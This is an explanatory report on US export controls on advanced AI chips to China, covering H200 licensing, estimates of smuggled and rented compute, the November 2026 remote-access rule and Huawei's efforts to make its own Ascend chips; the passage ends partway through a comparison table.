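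*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that a company that met security standards could apply for its own chip allowance, which would not count against the host country's allocation. BIS also planned to control exports of the weights of some advanced closed models, because a country that could not buy the chips might otherwise obtain a model trained on them.

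Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the administration did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies.

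### Washington releases the H20 and Beijing refuses it

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that officials should have compared the H20 with the best chip China could produce in quantity, rather than with the best American chips. By that standard the H20 was a large improvement, especially in memory. He proposed a limit that would stay just ahead of Chinese production, so that American companies could compete without giving Chinese developers much they could not get at home. BIS would need reliable information about Chinese factories to set such a limit, and it would have to allow exports of stronger chips as those factories improved.

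In August 2025 the White House agreed to let Nvidia and its American rival AMD sell their chips in China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). An export licence normally depends on whether a sale would harm national security, and giving the government a share of the revenue doesn't reduce that risk.

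Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the chips, citing security concerns. Nvidia had promised its customers about 700,000 H20s, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that the company stopped production. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) notes that in the autumn of 2025 Nvidia reported only about $50 million in quarterly H20 sales. Its total revenue was $57 billion.

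### H200 sales and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25%. AMD and Intel would receive similar permission. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but about the same processing power, so its TPP is also roughly 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

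The government collects its 25% as an import duty. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States for inspection and pays the duty before sending them on to China. This route also helps with a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit fills the gap that the H20 had exposed. AMD's MI325X falls narrowly under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. According to BIS's summary, the change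 applies only to chips already on sale in the United States, which should prevent companies from designing new ones just under the limits.

An applicant for a licence also has to meet several conditions:

- The exports must not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- The combined TPP exported to China and Macau must not exceed half of the TPP that American customers have received in the same product.
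- An independent laboratory based in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to check that the chips match their stated specifications.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and six other countries.
- Neither the buyers nor the remote users may be military or military-intelligence organisations.

The buyer also needs permission before it gives a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the application. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries and for chips shipped to China from outside the United States.

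The volume cap is based on every unit sold to American customers since the product went on sale, so a popular older chip has a high limit. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy at the White House under Biden, estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips to go to China. He also expected the government to have difficulty enforcing the customer checks, as The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* reports. After a US laboratory confirms what a chip does, a Chinese cloud company still decides who uses it.

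### What reached China

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia aimed to start shipping by mid-February 2026 and expected its initial orders to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese officials had not yet agreed to any purchases.

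The Taiwanese news site UDN's *美中審批卡關 輝達推動H200晶片銷中相關時間軸* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. In late January Beijing conditionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, but the conditions were so strict that the companies did not place orders. In March Nvidia stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity to Rubin. The first small batches reached Chinese companies in August. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that exports were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

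The American government had approved far more. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips requested from December 2025 to May 2026, according to licensing data the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026. Tencent was approved for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four among companies it alleges have ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, called it "astonishing" that such companies accounted for more than 30% of the approved chips.

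In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to two anonymous sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Another source said several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

Nvidia's sales figures fit the lower number better. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25. By then, CNA reports, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, which was nearly $40,000 a chip. If Nvidia charged that earlier price or somewhat less, it sold perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 chips. It cannot have counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sales that quarter, because $2.4 billion divided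 by 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. The stock may have belonged to Nvidia or to intermediaries, or Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales earlier.

Beijing held back mainly because it wanted to avoid the dependence on American chips that US supporters of the sales hoped to create. It had spent years building up a domestic chip industry, and officials feared that imports would take customers from it. They also had to consider that a future American president could stop the sales. But a complete ban would have hurt Chinese AI developers, so officials looked for compromises. In December 2025 they considered requiring companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase. By July 2026 they were prepared to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s for training models while steering companies towards Chinese chips for inference, according to a report in The Information cited by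 CNA.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia left unclear whether the halt was permanent.

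The legal position did not change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and blamed the low sales on a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The licence applications covered 3.4 million chips, which suggests that Chinese companies wanted H200s, but they could not place large orders without Beijing's approval.

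The US government was meanwhile moving towards tighter limits. According to the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on November 29 that the government would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Four days later, at a Senate hearing with Huang, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of such chips, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

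### The case for selling

The simplest argument for selling to China is that more revenue lets Nvidia spend more on its next chip. Huang has valued China's AI chip market at $50 billion. But Nvidia has grown quickly while China's share of its revenue has fallen, from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024 and less than 8% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. Losing China would reduce Nvidia's profits, but it is hard to argue that the company needs those sales to pay for research.

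A better argument for the sales rests on software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools that the company has developed since the 2000s. AI developers who build on CUDA can draw on a large body of tested code and many engineers who know it, but they have to rewrite and retest much of their work to switch to Huawei's chips. If Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei has fewer customers who report faults and write software for its products. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, America would have lost. He was debating market share, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), but the argument also applies to political influence, because Washington can threaten to withhold chips only from companies that still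 use them.

The argument depends on American chips replacing Chinese ones. When chips are scarce, a Chinese company may buy every H200 and Huawei chip it can get, so the imports would add to its computing power without taking sales from Huawei. Beijing can also guarantee sales for Chinese chipmakers, as the proposal to tie H200 purchases to purchases of Chinese chips would have done.

Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea of keeping China dependent "a delusion". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China would build its own chip industry in any case and that sales would only help it in the meantime. Amodei and Huang both have a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Huang's company profits from selling to them.

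Beijing's restrictions on the H200 support part of each side's case. Officials would have had little reason to impose them if they thought imports posed no threat to Chinese chipmakers, so Huang is probably right that the products compete. But the restrictions show that Beijing can limit dependence on imports whenever it chooses. Whether the US controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking is a separate question that depends on what Huawei and its suppliers can produce.

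A less powerful product than the H200 might keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's CUDA software with less risk to US security. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The cards comply with American export rules and run CUDA, so if Nvidia delivers them, Chinese programmers will keep using its software without the H200.

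### The case for denial

Opponents of the sales stress the computing power that China would gain. Moolenaar argued in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of any one chip. A developer with enough older chips can still train a powerful model, though it needs more electricity and more work to connect them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that Hopper chips were the main processors in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which the leading AI companies were still using even though it was old by Nvidia's standards.

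Khan estimated in January 2026 that the rule would permit the sale of two million chips, and that these would equal all the computing power owned by a typical American frontier AI company. The table compares later figures with his estimate. It counts every chip as an H200, which slightly understates the power of the AMD chips.

| Quantity | Chips | Share of Khan's two million |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from Washington, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 170% |
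| Approved by Washington in the same period | 879,000 | 44% |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | 30% |
| Total Beijing was reportedly willing to allow, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | Under 10% |
| Obtained by each of several large Chinese companies | About 10,000 | 0.5% |

Measured by TPP, the approved chips have at least as much processing power as 5.9 million H20s, more than eight times the number Nvidia had promised Chinese customers in 2025. But the chips known to have arrived probably amount to a few per cent of a typical American frontier company's computing power.

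Khan's figure is also an upper limit. It depends on Nvidia being able to supply two million chips and on Beijing admitting them. Chinese companies can also obtain some American computing power by renting it abroad or smuggling chips. If H200 sales replaced some of that, China's total would rise by less than the computing power of the chips sold. The sales would also be spread among many companies, while Khan's comparison is with a single one.

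In making the military case against the sales, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, two senior Democrats in Congress, pointed out that American law calls for limits on goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They also quoted a Justice Department description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. But most of the approved buyers whose names the committee released are commercial internet companies, and their place on the Pentagon's list does not show what they would do with an H200. The danger is that military use would be hard to detect. A Chinese company could train a model for customer service and later adapt it for military planning, or rent its chips to a customer that hid its identity.

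Kessler answered in January that controls should change with technology and that limited H200 sales would strengthen America's "technology ecosystem". The case for that policy is weaker because the sales have not given Washington lasting influence over Chinese buyers. Buyers get the computing power with the chips and keep it even if relations break down. They would become dependent on American chips only after years of steady sales, which either government could end at any time.

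## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies get only a small part of the American computing power they use through licensed sales. They get far more through two gaps in the controls on shipments. The first is diversion, in which an intermediary buys chips for use in a country such as Malaysia and then sends them to China without a licence. The second is remote access, in which the chips stay in that country and a Chinese company rents them over the internet. Diversion breaks American law, but renting appeared to be legal until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule aimed at both.

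### How the computing power reaches China

Diversion works because a seller usually deals only with the first buyer. A company in a country to which exports need no licence orders servers, says it will use them locally, and then resells them. The servers may pass through several more firms on the way to China, and neither the manufacturer nor BIS can normally track them.

Renting doesn't require anyone to lie about where the hardware is, because the chips stay outside China. A Chinese developer sends its code and training data to a foreign data centre, trains the model there and downloads the finished weights.

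As Washington tightened its rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, a much higher rank than the size of their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many served Chinese customers without leaving those countries.

The law on renting was unclear. Since October 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. BIS did not say whether that covered a Malaysian data centre that bought chips for itself and rented them to a Chinese company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing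 to the user. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS gave exporters a narrower warning in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

Washington may have had reasons not to restrict renting. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that renting let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services, and preserved leverage for later. A government can order a data centre to cut off a tenant, but it can't recover a chip that is already in Shenzhen. That leverage is limited because the tenant keeps any model it has already trained.

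### Estimates of smuggled chips

No one has reliable records of smuggling, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that have become public. Using this method, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. That median would have been around 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%.

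*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates the total smuggled into China through the end of 2025. It counts in H100-equivalents, so one newer chip may count as several H100s. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After Epoch AI allowed for undetected smuggling, its median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented cases make the lower end fairly solid, but the rest of the range depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which no one can observe.

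Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the difference of roughly $3 billion "consistent with" smuggling. This cautious wording is sensible because trading partners' records rarely match.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would run about 1.1 million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server and cooling. This is above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and SemiAnalysis wrote almost a year after the period that Epoch AI covered.

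Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that Taiwan records where goods are going, while China records where they were made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as a Taiwanese import in China, but Taiwan doesn't count it as an export to China. The gap shows that many servers take an indirect route, which is legal for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of them contain AI chips because the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averages $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, a price only AI servers reach. They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

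They overstate the reliability of the public trade figures by calling them "infallible". The average price is good evidence that the shipments include AI servers, but it can't show how many there are or whether they had licences. Licensed H200s also start in Taiwan and reach China through the United States, so some may appear in the same Chinese statistics. The 1.5-gigawatt total comes from SemiAnalysis's wider data, some of which it sells to subscribers and some of which comes from private sources. The published customs figures make large-scale smuggling more plausible but don't confirm the total.

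### Estimates of rented chips

Rented chips are also hard to count because data centres, although they are legal businesses, don't normally publish lists of tenants, and a Chinese company may rent through an intermediary. The Institute for Progress put the computing power available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million (22%) through remote access, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on coverage in the South China Morning Post. The institute expected rented capacity to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, almost a third of a total of 8.8 million. It was urging Washington to restrict renting at the time, so the November rule may already have made that forecast out of date.

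ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates a similar share, roughly a fifth as of November 2026. In April the newsletter had put it at more than a third. The drop came with a new model of China's computing supply, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies rented less. The size of the revision gives a fair idea of how uncertain these figures are.

ChinaTalk's analysts think the average understates how much renting helps Chinese developers. Rented Nvidia chips tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese chips, which makes them more useful for training frontier models. They estimate that rented clusters give Chinese developers roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about a third of their compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

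The smuggled and rented shares can't simply be added together, because Epoch AI's estimate of a third is for the end of 2025, the rental estimates are for 2026, and each group uses its own total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the April count, estimates the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, far below the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million. Still, every recent estimate implies that Chinese companies get a substantial part of their computing power in ways that the licensing figures don't show.

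Evidence about individual models is thinner. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese developers bear the "fingerprint" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. If he is right, the developers must have rented the chips or used smuggled ones, but the fingerprint can't distinguish between the two. Critics have also accused Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, of training partly on restricted chips in Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the accusations against the company entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

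### The Megaspeed affair

The rule on remote access came out during a scandal over one of Nvidia's customers, the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed International. According to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion. In 2025 the company faced claims that it was illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore said it was investigating. In December of that year, Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" of such exports.

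In October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had found a close relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. The agencies had reportedly concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. China denied the allegation. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair in a message to employees on November 8, without naming the woman. He denied knowing of any ties between Alice Huang and the Chinese government, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Jensen Huang has resigned as the CEO of Nvidia* (2026). The article also relays a report in The Information that she and her family built a network of companies to acquire Nvidia chips. One of the companies reportedly arranged purchases worth $7.5 billion, including banned chips.

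No court has ruled on any of this. Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls* reports that Singapore found too little evidence to prosecute Alice Huang for espionage, though it barred her from returning and warned her about inaccurate company disclosures. Megaspeed said it would cooperate with American investigators and had hired a law firm to count its chips. The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* reports that Nvidia opened an inquiry and said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets.

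Huang resigned on November 12, after further reports about his private life. By then Trump had announced an FBI investigation, and three Republican committee chairmen had asked Huang for a closed-door briefing. The case also drew attention to the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS. ChinaTalk reports an unproven accusation that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled a crackdown on diversion.

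BIS (2026) announced the new rule three days after the resignation, saying that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't normally disclaim their own rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue this one. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content, since policy analysts had been asking for such a rule for a year and 132 pages of regulation take longer than three days to write.

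About a week later, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. According to ChinaTalk, Trump had pressured the board to do so. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on December 3.

### What the rule requires

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Its main provision controls how data centres use advanced chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's processing power. The control also covers access by companies based in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, and by foreign subsidiaries of all these companies.

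An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. National Law Review made the same calculation for other chips.

| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 334 |
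| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | About 54,000 | 223 |

This is a small cluster for an AI developer. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

BIS tried to close several obvious loopholes in the limit. A company can't avoid it by spreading chips over linked data centres, which share work over a network and operate as one. Renting through a middleman doesn't avoid it either, because according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one.

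An exporter selling chips to a data centre must obtain the data centre's checks on its tenants, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping. After delivery, an operator that begins serving Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence for the change, even if it had nothing to do with the original import.

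The rule excludes recommender systems, the software that ranks products on a shopping site or videos on a social network. A data centre needs no licence for compute that serves only this purpose, though someone must file a report with BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. A Chinese social media company could therefore keep using foreign chips to choose which videos people see, but it couldn't use the same chips to train a chatbot.

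Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS guidance of December 1 gives the deadline as February 17, 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The rule does not define "significant", although lawyers assume it means the 12-million limit.

A separate provision, aimed at diversion, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, as long as the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved organisations.

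The American exemption covers only these destination licences. A US company can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without one, but it still needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese customers.

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now says that chips were always "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them indirectly or used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power, and it advises anyone who broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the earlier advice about computing services have reason to feel misled. Washington can also use the reinterpretation to threaten companies that signed their Chinese tenants years ago.

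### First effects

Suppliers and lenders pulled back quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

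Some of this began before the rule. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. By late November the region had more computing capacity than it had customers for, according to a Bloomberg article cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

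Zhipu shows the clearest sign of trouble among Chinese developers. Its GLM-5.5 model was due in November, but Reuters reported on November 26 that it was behind schedule, and one source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week, and existing operators still had almost three months to apply for licences, so it can hardly explain the whole delay. Zhipu may have lost access earlier, when Nvidia and its customers became more careful. American developers were also making it harder to train on their models' outputs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects this to slow intermediate releases first, and thinks limits on remote access will matter more for the large initial training runs behind a new flagship model.

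Losing overseas computing power would hurt Moonshot more. Lin cites an unnamed person familiar with the company's operations, who said that losing all of it could lengthen the time between major releases from about six months to more than a year. Paul Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than some other developers.

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add six months to the American lead. The gain depends on how much computing capacity Chinese developers rent and whether they can replace it with Chinese or smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's analysts sharply revised their estimate of the rented capacity this year. A crackdown on renting makes smuggling more profitable, so the data-centre control will have its full effect only if the five-country licences curb smuggling.

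Beijing has rejected the accusations of spying and of illicit training, but ChinaTalk raises the possibility that Xi might not mind the rule itself. His government had already been holding back H200 imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, and a developer that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia is more likely to become a Huawei customer. The rule would hurt companies such as Moonshot, which would have fewer good chips in the meantime.

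### Doubts about enforcement

BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year under the rule and will judge them case by case. ChinaTalk notes that BIS has stated no factors for deciding them. The Commerce Department could refuse nearly all of them or approve most without changing the rule. ChinaTalk's analysts think the rule is a strong tool but doubt that Commerce will use it, particularly after Trump helped bring Huang back.

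Even officials who want to trace ownership will find it difficult. A Chinese developer can rent chips through a new company whose owners are hard to identify, much as smugglers use such companies to buy them. It could also rent just under 758 H100s from each of several unrelated data centres. Chips spread across unlinked sites would be awkward to use for a single large training run but adequate for running finished models.

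Washington will need help from the countries where the chips are. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department threatens import restrictions and Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which investigators could compare with American sales records.

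The largest remaining gap in the export controls is inside the United States. A chip installed in Virginia hasn't been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent it, or build its own data centre there and use it from abroad. ChinaTalk expects the government to address this, but BIS may not be able to do so alone. The Carnegie Endowment says BIS's export powers don't cover domestic sales, even to a foreign company's subsidiary.

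BIS may also have exceeded its powers abroad. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control access to chips through cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The bill has some support in both parties but has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. Companies can submit comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

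Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would address diversion by requiring companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). One method is to have a chip answer signals from computers whose positions are known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This would reveal that a server had moved from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, but not who was using one that had stayed in Kuala Lumpur.

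The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills in April 2026, and American Action Forum also lists the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act among the proposals before Congress. Any of these bills that the current Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

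## Huawei and China's effort to make its own AI chips

Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, designs China's most widely used AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 chips together will have less than 4% of the processing power of the chips Nvidia makes this year. Two shortages cause most of the gap. Chinese factories lack the machines that print the finest circuits, which limits the power of each chip, and they can't make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which limits the number of chips Huawei can finish.

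### Printing chips without EUV

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. ASML's EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines in Chinese factories use 193 nanometres.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, gets around this by splitting the pattern for each of the chip's finest layers into several simpler ones. It prints and etches the first set of lines, then prints the next set in the gaps. Every pass must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. The extra passes take more machine time, and each one adds to the risk of spoiling the chip.

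SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC fits about 224 million with the process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that two-to-one advantage until at least 2030. SMIC is also slower. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

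Defects do the most damage to large chips. If they fall at random, the share of good chips is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, the share of chips that work, but Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of chips would work at 800 square millimetres, about the size of Nvidia's largest pieces of silicon, or dies. Huawei has responded by using smaller dies. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. In Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%.

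### The shortage of memory

Huawei has so far relied heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite American controls. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American restrictions on them took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains of both stockpiles in 2026.

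The main Chinese replacement for Korean HBM would come from CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory chips that are stacked to make HBM. CXMT is highly profitable and has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. But *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT has sent customers samples of HBM3E, the type used on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but in tests the samples performed more like the previous generation. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

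Huawei designs HBM too, but doesn't say who makes it. Huawei will describe a new version at an engineering conference in 2027, according to the Russian report *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). The design bonds whole wafers of memory directly to one another instead of connecting the layers with vertical wires through the silicon. It has twice as many data lines as the current international standard, HBM4. But the wafers have to align very precisely, which could reduce the yield and raise the cost.

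The shortage has already shaped Huawei's products. An AI model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer, which depends more on fast memory. Huawei sells the Ascend 950PR for the first stage and the 950DT, with faster memory, for the second. Huawei calls the memory in both chips HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to the slower, cheaper memory in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. That would let Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

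### Ascend chips against Nvidia's

Huawei published a three-year roadmap for its AI chips in 2025. At its annual conference in September 2026, it said the Ascend 960 would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The table shows speed on 4-bit numbers in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations a second. The Ascend specifications come from Tom's Hardware and the Nvidia figures from Epoch AI.

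| Chip | Available | 4-bit petaflops | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
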